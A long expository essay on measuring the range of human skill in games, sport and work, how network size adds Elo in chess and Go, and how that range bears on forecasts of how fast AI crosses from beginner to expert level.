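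The 40 for full-board Go, however, counts narrow steps of 60%. Cauwet and colleagues start from an estimate by S. Ravera, who used European ratings to find 13 classes of player between 20 kyu and 9 dan, each winning about 75% of games against the next. Multiplying by 2.7 gives 35 classes at 60%, and they settle on 40 after looking at other ratings. At 75%, Go has 13 classes and chess about 14 or 15. The European formula now in use gives Go a slightly wider range of 3,209 Elo between a 30-kyu beginner and the best human, which is 17 steps at 75% or 46 at 60%.

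So most of Go's lead over chess in the right-hand column comes from mixing two step sizes. Robertie's own figure of 40 for Go is harder to explain. He writes that, of the games on his list, he has real experience only with chess, backgammon and hold'em poker. He may have counted ranks, since the Go scale has about 40 from 30 kyu to the best human. But at 10 kyu, a player who is one rank stronger wins only 58% of games.

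Both ends of the count are uncertain. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts human chess ratings between roughly 500 and 3,000, depending on the pool of players, which would make 13 steps. The lower end is the bigger problem because it depends entirely on who counts as a player. Cauwet and colleagues illustrate this with a set of absurd Go players. Each player starts by spelling out a number in stones at the edge of the board, and resigns if the opponent's number is lower. Every player beats all those with higher numbers, so the set has as many steps as there are numbers, although none of the players can play Go. The forum discussion *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* gives another example, a game in which the taller person wins, which has a depth of about 7 billion if height can be measured precisely enough.

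A long ladder therefore shows only that differences between people reliably decide the contest. *Depth in Strategic Games* (Frank Lantz and colleagues, 2017) instead ties depth to how much a player improves by thinking more. The height contest has no depth in this sense, because thinking doesn't change a person's height. *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth* (2019) takes up this idea and proposes running a collection of programs on a set of benchmark games to see whether several measures of depth agree.

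### Luck, match length and draws

The number of steps also depends on what counts as one contest. Robertie picks contests that last four to five hours, which means a single game of chess but a 25-point match in backgammon. Suppose one player wins 55% of single games against another, an edge of 35 Elo points. Over 25 games, the same player comes out ahead 69% of the time, an edge of about 140 points. Making the contest 25 times as long multiplies the number of steps by four, even though neither player's skill has changed. This may be why backgammon has 8 steps in one list and 4 in the other. One suggestion in the forum discussion is to rank games by Elo per unit of time, which would correct for length but would still rank the height contest first.

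Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, looked for a test that courts could use to tell games of skill from games of chance. They started every player at a rating of zero and adjusted the ratings after each match in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. For each game, they chose the scale of adjustment that best predicted the results. In a game of pure luck, past results don't help predict future ones, so the best adjustments are tiny and the ratings hardly spread. The more skill matters, the larger the standard deviation of the ratings. The table gives their results for players with at least 25 matches.

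| Game | Standard deviation, in Elo | Chance of beating a player one standard deviation weaker | Matches needed to be ahead with 75% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83% | 1 |
| Tennis | 219 | 78% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 3 |
| Skat | 29 | 54% | 65 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 89 |
| Poker, two players | 23 | 53% | 105 |
| Crazy eights, two players | 15 | 52% | 239 |

The last column relates standard deviations to Robertie's steps. If backgammon players always competed over 89 matches, one standard deviation would equal one step. In chess, one standard deviation is nearly one step in a single game.

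Luck narrows the range. Duersch and colleagues invented a game called 50%-chess, in which a coin flip replaces half of all chess results. A player who would score 90% at chess scores 70% at this game, so a lead of 382 Elo shrinks to 147. The world champion would score only 75% against a beginner, so the entire range between them is one of Robertie's steps. The standard deviation in 50%-chess is 45 points, about a quarter of that in real chess. Duersch and colleagues had to replace about three quarters of the results to make the spread as small as poker's.

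Skill counts for little in a single poker match, but Duersch and colleagues point out that online professionals can make a living by playing a great many matches and choosing weak opponents. In the study's two-player poker data, the average gap between opponents was 1.32 standard deviations, twice the 0.66 of chess, where tournaments tend to pair equal players and players tend to seek equal opponents out of pride.

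These standard deviations describe particular groups of players. The chess data cover tournament games from 2000 to 2016, and the Go data come from even games on the Online Go Server. The tennis data cover only men on the professional circuits, so the spread among everyone who plays tennis must be far wider than 219 points. The poker players had all paid $3.50 to enter, a stake that gives the best professionals little reason to play. Everyone's rating starts at zero, so players with few matches may not have reached their proper rating. Consistent with this, the standard deviations grow when Duersch and colleagues require more matches per player, steeply at first and then slowly.

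A measure of the game itself, rather than of its players, can rank games differently. *Quantifying Skill and Chance* (2025), by David H. Silver (not DeepMind's David Silver), models a game as a tree of decisions and random events and compares how much each affects the outcome. Its index runs from −1 for a coin toss to 1 for chess, with backgammon at 0 and poker at 0.33. Duersch and colleagues, however, find a slightly wider spread of skill in backgammon than in poker. Both results can be right, because a game can leave plenty of room for skill even if the people who play it for $3.50 are about equally good.

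Draws narrow the range by limiting how much the stronger player can score. If a share d of games ends in a draw and the stronger player wins all the rest, that player's score is 1 − d/2. This comes to 75% when half the games are drawn and 60% when 80% are. Two players who draw 80% of their games therefore cannot be a 75% step apart, however much more one of them knows. Draughts is the most extreme case. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved by computer in 2007 that the game is a draw with perfect play, and strong human players had long drawn most of their games against each other. A champion close to perfection cannot pull further ahead of them, which helps to explain why draughts has so few steps even though it involves no luck.

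Larger boards tend to widen the range of playing strength, as Jones found in Hex. Cauwet and colleagues ran programs with different amounts of search on small and large versions of several games. In NoGo, a relative of Go that forbids captures, the gap between the weakest and strongest programs grew from 186 Elo on a 5-by-5 board to 263 on a 6-by-6 board. In Chinese Dark Chess, where players turn over hidden pieces, doubling the board increased the gap from 271 Elo to 324.

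The opening rule can affect the range of skill as much as board size does. If the first move nearly decides the game, the better player gains little from stronger play afterwards. Under the pie rule, one player makes the first move and the other may then swap sides, so the first player looks for a balanced move. The pie rule widened the range among the same programs from 947 to 1,186 Elo on one board in the connection game Y, but made no difference in NoGo on the 5-by-5 board.

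### What a larger network adds in chess

Doubling the size of a Go network adds about 200 Elo, or about one of Robertie's steps. If doubling added as much in chess, his 14 steps would take 14 doublings, or a network about 16,000 times as large. Chess researchers have measured networks of several sizes, though mostly without search, and found much smaller gains.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first known as "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search", Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained transformers to predict Stockfish 16's estimate of the winning chances after a given move in a given position. Stockfish is a strong conventional chess engine. The training data were about 15 billion of its estimates, covering every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest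 prediction, without looking any further ahead.

In a tournament among programs, the network with 9 million parameters reached 2,025 Elo, the one with 136 million reached 2,259 and the one with 270 million reached 2,299. The largest is 4.9 doublings bigger than the smallest and 274 points stronger, so each doubling added an average of 56 points. When Monroe and colleagues rated the same three networks in their own tournament, the average gain was 52 points per doubling.

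Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained two networks of a different design on games that the program Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. The one with 6 million parameters reached a rating of 2,105, and the one with about 240 million reached 2,347. That is a gain of 45 points per doubling of parameters, even though the larger network also learned from nearly ten times as many games. KataGo's nested networks gain a similar amount in Go, about 40 points per doubling, when they play without search.

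Without search, a 75% step in chess therefore takes three or four doublings in network size. At 56 points per doubling, 1,000 Elo would take 18 doublings, or a network about 250,000 times as large. But it makes little sense to extend the rate that far. The networks all play well, so the rate is untested in the lower part of the human range. They also learn by imitating Stockfish, and a network has little chance of overtaking the teacher it copies. With the thinking time it had when it labelled the positions, Stockfish rated 2,711 in the same tournament. The gain per doubling fell from 60 points between the two smaller networks to 40 between the two larger ones, although the margins of error are too wide to prove a decline.

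Too little data can also cancel the benefit of a larger network. Ruoss and colleagues found that networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, learning the peculiarities of their examples, when they trained on only 10,000 games. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports a similar result for a plain chess transformer. When trained on 10,000 games, the transformer did best with 2 layers, choosing the right move 23.3% of the time, compared with 21.6% with 16 layers. When trained on 100,000 games, it did best with 4 layers, at 36.9%.

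Design made a larger difference than any of these increases in size. Monroe and colleagues compared a transformer called Leela-CF with an older convolutional network, the type KataGo used before its transformers, at similar sizes (191 and 195 million parameters). When each network played its first choice without search, the transformer was 278 points stronger, as much as Ruoss and colleagues gained from five doublings. Part of this advantage comes from a component that represents how squares relate to each other as pieces move. Two opposite corners, for example, are far apart on the board but only one move apart for a bishop. In the full engine, which uses search, the transformer's advantage shrank to a little over 100 points.

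A much smaller network can still gain more from extra search than the network it learned from. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, the full network rose from 1,658 Elo with no search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A small copy trained to imitate the full network gained 176 points from the same increase and reached 2,873. It was still 378 points weaker, which is about two of Robertie's steps.

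It is also uncertain where these programs belong on the human scale. The 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues had a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there. That difference of almost 600 points is three 75% steps, or more than a fifth of the distance from a beginner to the champion by Robertie's count. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would play on, that the two pools' ratings are on different scales, and that programs punish tactical slips more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They note that nobody has tested one at the slow time limits of serious tournaments, and that the only reported games against a person outside Lichess are a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2,100.

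### Running, remembering and other measurable capacities

Outside games, the human range usually looks much narrower, at least when measured as the ratio of the highest value to the lowest. The psychologist David Wechsler collected such ratios in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), for physical traits such as height and for performances such as running and memorising. He left out roughly the most extreme person in a thousand at each end. For most of the traits and performances, the highest remaining value was no more than two or three times the lowest.

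In a large city marathon, the winner takes a little over two hours, the middle finisher about four and a half, and the last official finishers usually six to eight. The winner is a bit more than twice as fast as the typical runner and three to four times as fast as the slowest official finishers. But these runners chose to enter, and most trained for months. Many adults could not finish a marathon at all, so the ratio cannot be calculated for them.

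Wechsler's rule holds only for things that nearly everyone can do to some degree. If a task is so hard that the lowest score is zero, the ratio of best to worst is infinite, and if the lowest score is close to zero, a small change in it can double the ratio. Mental test scales also often have no natural zero. Somebody who answers 40 questions correctly has not shown twice the ability of somebody who answers 20, since the extra questions may be much harder. Ratios of poker winnings make even less sense, because the typical player loses money.

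### Output at work

John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch (1990), in *Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity*, gathered studies that had counted what individual employees produced. After correcting for measurement error and for employers not hiring or keeping everyone, they found that the standard deviation of output was about 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in jobs of medium complexity and 48% in complex ones. Output varied even more in sales jobs.

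The next table shows what these percentages would mean if output followed a bell curve.

| Job complexity | Best in 1,000, compared with average | Top 2%, compared with bottom 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Medium | 2.0 times | 4.6 times |
| High | 2.5 times | 49 times |

The right-hand column compares workers two standard deviations above and below the average. In complex jobs the ratio is 49, mostly because the bell curve puts the lower worker's output close to zero, at 4% of the average. The comparison with the average is much more reliable. By that measure, the best person in a thousand at a complex job does the work of two or three average people.

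In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis examined 198 samples covering more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A power law fitted better than a bell curve in over nine tenths of the samples. Very high values are rare under a power law, but much less rare than under a bell curve. For example, if the share of people above a given output falls with the square of that output, the best person in 1,000 produces about 22 times as much as the median person.

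James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in 2014 that this depends heavily on what one counts. O'Boyle and Aguinis used measures such as articles in leading journals, award nominations and election wins. Most people in a field have none or one of these and a few have many, so the counts cluster near zero with a long right tail, whatever the distribution of ability. A supervisor who could observe everything researchers do would probably see a more even spread. Aguinis, with Harry Joo and Kyle Bradley, later found that in most such samples the tail falls off faster than a power law.

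A similar objection applies in tennis, where a modest lead in skill can produce a heavy tail in prizes if it counts again in every round. Suppose one player has a 75% chance of winning each match in a seven-round knockout tournament, and the other players are evenly matched with each other. The stronger player wins the title with probability 0.75^7, or 13%, while each of the others has a chance of less than 1%. One of Robertie's steps therefore gives a player about 17 times as many titles as a 50% chance in each match would.

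In a famous software engineering result from 1968, Harold Sackman, Warren Erikson and Eugene Grant reported that the slowest of 12 experienced programmers took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug a program. Lutz Prechelt showed in 1999 that this figure mixed people who had worked under different conditions. He also objected to comparing the two extremes, because one person who gets stuck can determine the ratio. When he instead compared the typical times of slower and faster groups in a larger collection of experiments, the ratios were far smaller. Time on a set task also doesn't measure some of what makes a programmer valuable, such as choosing a design that saves others work later.

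### Why tasks trade places

The last table compares the typical person with the best one. For the five games, the gap is the highest rating Duersch and colleagues found among players with at least 25 matches. Everyone starts at zero and each two-player match only transfers points from one player to the other, so the average of all players stays at zero. The marathon row assumes that a runner's time varies by 3% from race to race.

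| Task and population | Typical to best | In 75% steps | In standard deviations | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, even games on one server | 1,432 Elo | 7.5 | 5.1 | Most top professionals |
| Tennis, professional men | 1,438 Elo | 7.5 | 6.6 | All amateurs |
| Chess, tournament players | 945 Elo | 5.0 | 5.5 | Casual players |
| Backgammon, online for money | 130 Elo | 0.7 | 5.2 | People who do not gamble |
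| Poker, two players, $3.50 entry | 123 Elo | 0.6 | 5.4 | High-stakes professionals |
| Marathon, city race | 2.2 times as fast | About 28 | Not calculated | People who do not train |
| Complex jobs, best in 1,000 | 2.5 times the output | Does not apply | 3.1 | People outside the occupation, despite corrections |

The range in Go is more than ten times as wide as in poker when counted in steps, but slightly narrower when measured in standard deviations. Measuring in standard deviations divides each gap by the spread of the same group of players. Luck shrinks both by a similar factor, so its effect cancels, and the result depends largely on the group's size and the shape of its upper tail. Steps are more useful for a comparison with network size, because doubling the network's size adds Elo points, and standard deviations don't show how many Elo points the range contains.

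The marathon moves even further. Its ratio of 2.2 is small compared with those for fortunes and publication counts in heavy-tailed professions, but its 28 steps are more than any game in the table has. Luck plays little part in a marathon, so a runner who is 3% faster wins about three races out of four, and the typical runner is dozens of such margins behind the winner. In backgammon, a large difference in understanding may change only a few results in a hundred. The number of steps therefore depends on how consistently the better competitor wins, which an output ratio doesn't measure.

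Two measures of skill can disagree even within a single game. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a chess network further on puzzles alone, it improved more at finding winning tactics than any of their other versions and solved the largest share of puzzles. But in actual play it was roughly 260 Elo weaker than the network it started from, a gap of more than one 75% step.

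## What the width of the range implies for people and for AI forecasts

People who disagree about whether the range of human ability is narrow or wide are often measuring different things. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, draws intelligence as a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near its left end, and the last two very close together. He objects to a shorter line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. In AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, Katja Grace argues instead that the human range seems large compared with the space below it.

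### A narrow band or a wide one

Yudkowsky argues that the gap in intelligence between two humans looks large to us because we only deal socially with other humans. In his comparison of brain designs, Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with at most minor genetic differences between them, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both. At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein belonged far to the right on a scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky would put a computer the size of a planet there instead. He admits that this example comes from science fiction and that generalising from fiction is a fallacy, but his argument about brain design does not depend on it.

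If the human range is narrow, AI might pass from the bottom to the top before anyone has time to react. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the width determines how long people will have between AI that can affect the economy and AI that can threaten humanity's survival. A long interval would let researchers improve their safety methods by trying them on weaker systems first.

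Grace compares performance instead. On most tasks, human performance goes down to zero, and her impression is that people are spread across the whole range from zero to the champion's level. She cites William Shockley's 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Programs also took decades to get from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and draughts.

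She replies to the argument from design that a shared design allows large differences in performance. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so everyone carries some. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it work worse, but this does not show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person can have nearly the same cognitive architecture as a healthy one.

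This reply also weakens Grace's own case, as she acknowledges. Mutations would produce variation in ability whether or not it is hard to make a human-level mind smarter. She concludes that one can infer very little about the pace of AI progress from this variation without knowing where it comes from.

Both of them can therefore be right, since two people can be close in design and far apart in performance. A forecaster also needs to know how much effort it takes to build a machine at each level, which can be estimated for Go. Networks of nearly the same design, with different numbers of blocks and channels, seem to cover the whole human range, so the weakest and strongest are as close in design as Yudkowsky's argument requires. But the strongest needs several hundred to several thousand times as many parameters as the weakest, so moving from one level to the other still takes considerable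 effort.

### What a large size ratio can mean in people

Human brain sizes vary too little to match the estimated ratio for Go networks, which is 480 to 12,000. In his post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt puts the standard deviation of human brain volume at about 12%. Someone five standard deviations above the median would then have a brain 2.2 times (1.12^7) as large as that of someone two below it.

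Capacity is also unlikely to limit human players. A brain has trillions of synapses, the nearest thing it has to parameters, while KataGo's 40-block network has 47 million parameters. But people have far less experience to learn from. Matthew Barnett points out in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* that AlphaGo took about a hundred million games to reach the level of Lee Sedol, who had played only about 50,000. The size exponent describes networks that have had all the training they can use, which no human player has had.

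Barnett argues that Yudkowsky and Grace are talking past each other because they don't separate the ability to learn from competence, or what a person has already learned. This distinction is close to the one between the trained and attained ranges. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, has played for several hours a day since he was five, so his lead over a casual player mostly reflects practice. Barnett expects much smaller differences among people who have practised equally, because people listen to lectures and read at similar speeds, and nobody seems able to avoid long, focused practice.

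In Hex, a program gains about 510 Elo points from ten times the training compute. If people gained as much from ten times the practice, it would take about 3,100 times as much practice to explain the trained range in Go, which is 1,783 Elo. Someone with 1/3,100 of Lee's experience would have played 16 games, too few to count as extensive training. Either people learn from their games at very different rates, or the rate for programs does not apply to people, who also learn from teachers, books and problems. The second explanation is very likely at least partly right, so the calculation cannot show how much learning ability varies.

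Barnett accepts that some people cannot learn calculus however hard they try. To explain this, he extends Grace's comparison with a broken machine. If someone breaks a different random part in each of 100 identical machines, some will stop, some will slow down and others will work as before. The best human learners would be those with the fewest broken parts. He expects that people with no broken parts would learn about equally well, although no such people exist. If he is right, most trained people should be near the top of the range, with fewer and fewer toward the bottom.

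Specialisation could also make people with similar brains differ in skill. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring the brains of Baduk (Go) experts*, scanned 17 young experts recruited through the Korea Baduk Association and 16 novices who knew the rules. The experts were 17 years old on average and had trained for 12.5 years. Their mean IQ was 93, against 101 for the novices. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and there was no evidence that the experts had a general advantage in intelligence. The experts had 11% to 12% more grey matter in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and 6% less in the right amygdala, which is involved in emotion. But the groups were small, and a single scan cannot show whether training had changed these brains or whether children with such brains were more likely to take up Go.

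Chess players show the same narrowness. *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions*, an editorial on differences in mental control, reports that experts and novices consistently differ in memory tests that use chessboards, but not in those that use faces or scenes. The blog post *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) discusses why someone can be brilliant in many fields but bad at mathematics. Poor connections or inefficient neurons throughout the brain don't explain this well, because they should make a person worse at nearly everything. The post offers no explanation that its author finds satisfactory.

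A Go network has only one task, so its size measures how much Go it can represent. If people can be compared to networks at all, the network should be compared to whatever part of a player's brain is devoted to the game, and nobody has measured that.

### Brain volume and IQ

The relation between brain size and intelligence provides another estimate of what scale is worth. Greenblatt assumes that a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger has an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. A tenfold increase in volume is

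ln(10) ÷ ln(1.12) ≈ 20 standard deviations of brain size,

which at 0.3 each gives 6 standard deviations of IQ. If brain volume corresponds to training compute, ten times the compute is then worth 6 standard deviations.

He also considers assumptions that lower the result. Developers usually split additional training compute between a larger network and more data, so ten times the compute makes the network only about three times as large. This halves the estimate to 3. Larger brains may also have more synapses per unit of volume. If the number of synapses grows with the square of volume, the estimate is again 3. Greenblatt gives 5 for a case halfway between proportional and square growth, in which each standard deviation of size brings 19% more synapses, but the same arithmetic yields about 4.

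The correlation of 0.3 is uncertain. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review, lists values of 0.24 from 148 samples, 0.31 when a reanalysis included only healthy adults, and 0.39 in the studies with better intelligence tests. It also gives 0.276 for 18,426 people from UK Biobank, the sample that Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) describe in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*. Another large study found 0.19, according to *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, which adds that publication bias may have inflated older values. For correlations from 0.19 to 0.39, Greenblatt's simplest calculation gives 4 to 8 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

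A more serious problem is that a correlation does not show what enlarging a brain would do. As Greenblatt mentions, ageing shrinks brains and also lowers IQ in other ways, and a person with fewer harmful mutations may have both a larger brain and a better one. Men and women differ substantially in average brain size but little or not at all in average intelligence, so other features of the brain must be able to compensate for size. The calculation also extends a pattern seen among normal brains to one 20 standard deviations larger, while even a brain twice the median volume would be only 6 standard deviations above the median. On the other hand, a person with a larger brain gets no extra experience to learn from, whereas a developer can increase a network's size and its training data together. Greenblatt gives the result little weight, though it raises his overall estimate somewhat.

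### From width to years

The width of a range becomes a forecast only when it is combined with a rate of growth:

years to cross = doublings in the range ÷ doublings per year.

A size ratio of 480 is 8.9 doublings, and a ratio of 12,000 is 13.6. The table applies different growth rates to both. The third row uses Greenblatt's estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more arithmetic, grows about 15-fold a year. If network size rises with the 0.5 to 0.62 power of compute, it would grow more slowly, doubling about 2 to 2.4 times a year. The last row uses the growth rate from GPT-1 in 2018 to GPT-3 in 2020.

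| Growth in network size | 480-fold range | 12,000-fold range |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling every two years | 18 years | 27 years |
| One doubling a year | 9 years | 14 years |
| Following effective compute at 15-fold a year | 4–5 years | 6–7 years |
| Five doublings a year | 2 years | 3 years |

Crossing the same human range can thus take two years or 27, depending on the rate of growth. A 25-fold error in the size ratio changes the crossing time by only about half, while the growth rates in the table differ by a factor of ten. A forecast of dates therefore depends more on how fast developers will scale up than on the exact width of the range.

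AI Impacts has measured how long programs took to get from beginner level to that of the best humans. The dates for Go come from AI Impacts' timeline of the whole attained range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a 1957 program that supposedly had a rating of 800 and ends in 2006, when a program's rating first exceeded the highest human one. It does not end with Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov in 1997, because winning one match does not prove a higher rating. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* uses Arthur Samuel's early program and the 1994 match between the program Chinook and the champion Marion Tinsley. Korzekwa (2020) covers the video game StarCraft. For image classification, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses a test in which the program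 or person gets five guesses at what a picture shows.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years | Main weakness of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 | Early programs had no proper ratings |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 | The source for the first rating is unclear |
| Draughts | 1956–1961 | 1994 | About 38, at least 33 | Tinsley drew six games, then withdrew ill |
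| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 | The program beat a strong professional, not the best |
| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Very few people took the test |

Image classification seems to be the exception, but its human range is poorly defined. The beginners were five volunteers who got between 74% and 89% of the pictures right. The expert was one person who had studied many of the categories and got 5.1% wrong. Nobody trains from childhood to label these pictures, so the test has no equivalent of a professional Go player. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* finds that programs diagnosing diabetic eye disease from photographs took about ten years to get from slightly below expert level to expert level.

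A wider range of skill does not necessarily take longer to cross. Programs covered the chess range used here, about 2,050 Elo, in 49 years. The range in Go, from a 30-kyu beginner to the best human, is about 3,200 Elo, and programs crossed it in at most 49 years, counting from the first Go program in 1968 to the end point in 2017. Go programs therefore gained strength at least one and a half times as fast as chess programs.

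These times depend on both the width of the range and the effort people put into crossing it, which varied. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) says that Go programs took about twenty years to go from losing to children, despite a heavy handicap in their favor, to beating the world's best players, but only six months to go from never having beaten a professional to being clearly better than a champion.

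The LessWrong commenter attributed this last stretch to a rapid increase in research and development. If a field has reached the median human's level and someone then increases the effort enormously, reaching the best human's level within a year would not be surprising. By the table's figures, a project that makes its network 480 times larger in one year crosses the smaller range in that year, even if the field previously needed two years for each doubling. The commenter expected general AI to cross the human range less abruptly, because investment would already be high when systems approached the average human, leaving less room to increase it.

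The attained range is also the wrong one for some forecasts, such as how long AI will take to go from matching ordinary trained professionals to overtaking the best experts. That should take less than 30 years, even without any increase in effort.

### Crossings since 2023

Recent crossings have been much faster. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a new rule from a few examples. Human testers average about 60%. The best AI score rose from 3.0% to 84.6% in the nine months from May 2025 to February 2026.

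Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts at these puzzles succeeded, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. They still count the benchmark as a human advantage, but they use scores up to the end of 2025, which the February result has since exceeded. They also note that at least some people solved nearly every puzzle. The best human solvers might therefore score well above 84.6%, and the nine months cover only the lower part of the human range.

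Other cases look similar. When researchers built GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model 39%. Models passed the experts within about a year. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached a silver-medal score after experts helped formalise the problems and the systems ran for days. A year later, a DeepMind model working in ordinary language reached a gold-medal score within the human time limit. Margondai and colleagues conclude that AI systems have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or above in one to two years. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also describes models quickly going from poor scores to better than human ones on some recent benchmarks.

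Faster scaling could account for much of the contrast with chess. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it doubles nearly eight times in two years. At one doubling every two years, the same growth would take about 16 years. Benchmarks also shorten the measured time, because their designers tend to choose tasks just beyond current systems, and companies then work on exactly those tasks. Some test questions also leak into training data, although the Olympiad problems were new.

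The crossing time can also depend on how long the task lasts. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison, reported by the Stanford AI Index in 2025, on a set of machine-learning research problems called RE-Bench. With a two-hour limit, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. The agents had by then passed the experts at the shorter time limit but not the longer one, so no single date describes the crossing.

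Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein. He did not withdraw the claim that there is far more room above Einstein than between the two. Both sides can find support in the recent record, since one or two years is very short compared with the 49 years in chess but much longer than the weeks or hours in some early forecasts of an AI takeoff.

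### Rank and standard deviations as measures of progress

AI progress is harder to measure once AI passes the best human, because there is no person at its level to compare it with. Greenblatt suggests two ways of extending the human scale. In his rank model, every tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank within a profession 20-fold, at least once it is in the top quarter. An AI as good as the 1,000th best engineer would thus become as good as the 50th best. In his standard-deviation model, ability follows a bell curve and every tenfold increase adds about 1.2 standard deviations. In both models, the same increase also allows three times as many copies of the AI to run, each 1.25 times as fast.

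He bases the second model mainly on language models. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, an American university entrance test, by 1.2 on the LSAT, the test for law schools, and by 1.9 on a calculus exam. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. OpenAI's successive reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and in a mathematics contest, probably with about ten times as much compute each time. He describes the margin of error on the 1.2 as huge.

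The Go estimates suggest a similar value. If the trained range is seven standard deviations wide and crossing it takes a network 480 to 12,000 times as large, a tenfold increase in size adds 1.7 to 2.6 standard deviations. If the best size grows with training compute as it does in Connect Four and Pentago, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 1.1 to 1.6. This is lower than the 2 to 4 that Greenblatt infers from AlphaGo Zero's training curve, which compares stages of a single run. The agreement with 1.2 is weak support for that figure, because the width of seven standard deviations is an assumption and the relation between size and compute comes from much smaller games.

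The two models already differ near the top of the human range. In a profession of 2 million people, moving from 1,000th place to first takes 2.3 tenfold increases in the rank model and 1.3 in the standard-deviation model. At 15-fold growth a year, that would take about two years in the rank model and a little over one in the other. Greenblatt thinks the two-year estimate better fits past experience in this part of the range.

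To extend rank beyond the best human, Greenblatt imagines many copies of the Earth, each with its own 2 million members of the profession, and asks how many Earths one would have to search to find someone as good as the AI. The next table starts from an AI that equals the best human on one Earth.

| Further increase in effective compute | Earths needed, rank model | Earths needed, standard-deviation model |
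|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 20 | About 900 |
| 100 times | 400 | About 3 million |
| 1,000 times | 8,000 | About 50 billion |

The models diverge because a bell curve thins out faster the further it gets from the median. Moving up one standard deviation near the median improves a person's rank about threefold, but the same move at six standard deviations improves it several hundredfold. Greenblatt prefers the standard-deviation model above the human range. He thinks the best Go program anyone could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, which the rank model would not predict. He doesn't take the billion Earths literally, because human variation must have a limit, perhaps 7 to 9 standard deviations above the median.

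The evidence from handicap stones makes Go a less convenient example than Greenblatt suggests. If the median trained person reaches 3 dan and the best human is seven stones and five standard deviations higher, one standard deviation is 1.4 stones. KataGo is 1.5 to 2 stones stronger than Shin Jin-seo, which puts it a little more than one standard deviation above the best human. Perfect play may be another one to three stones beyond KataGo, or two to four standard deviations above the best human. In Greenblatt's model, a thousandfold increase in effective compute should add 3.6 standard deviations, so there might be no room for improvement beyond that. Measured in Elo, the same programs are much further ahead of the best human. Greenblatt allows for such cases, saying that returns in some fields may diminish steeply just beyond the human range.

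A rank among humans can also be misleading before AI reaches the top. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates how close AI is to the best programmers by noting that only about 200 active users of the competition site Codeforces still had a higher rating than the best AI. But *ALE-Bench* (2025), a test based on algorithm design contests, found that the model o4-mini-high ranked in the top 11.8% of humans by rating and only in the top 22.3% by average performance. Its results were more uneven than those of people with a similar rating, and a few excellent ones had raised its rating above its usual level. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, questions the more basic assumption that all intelligences can be arranged on a single line.

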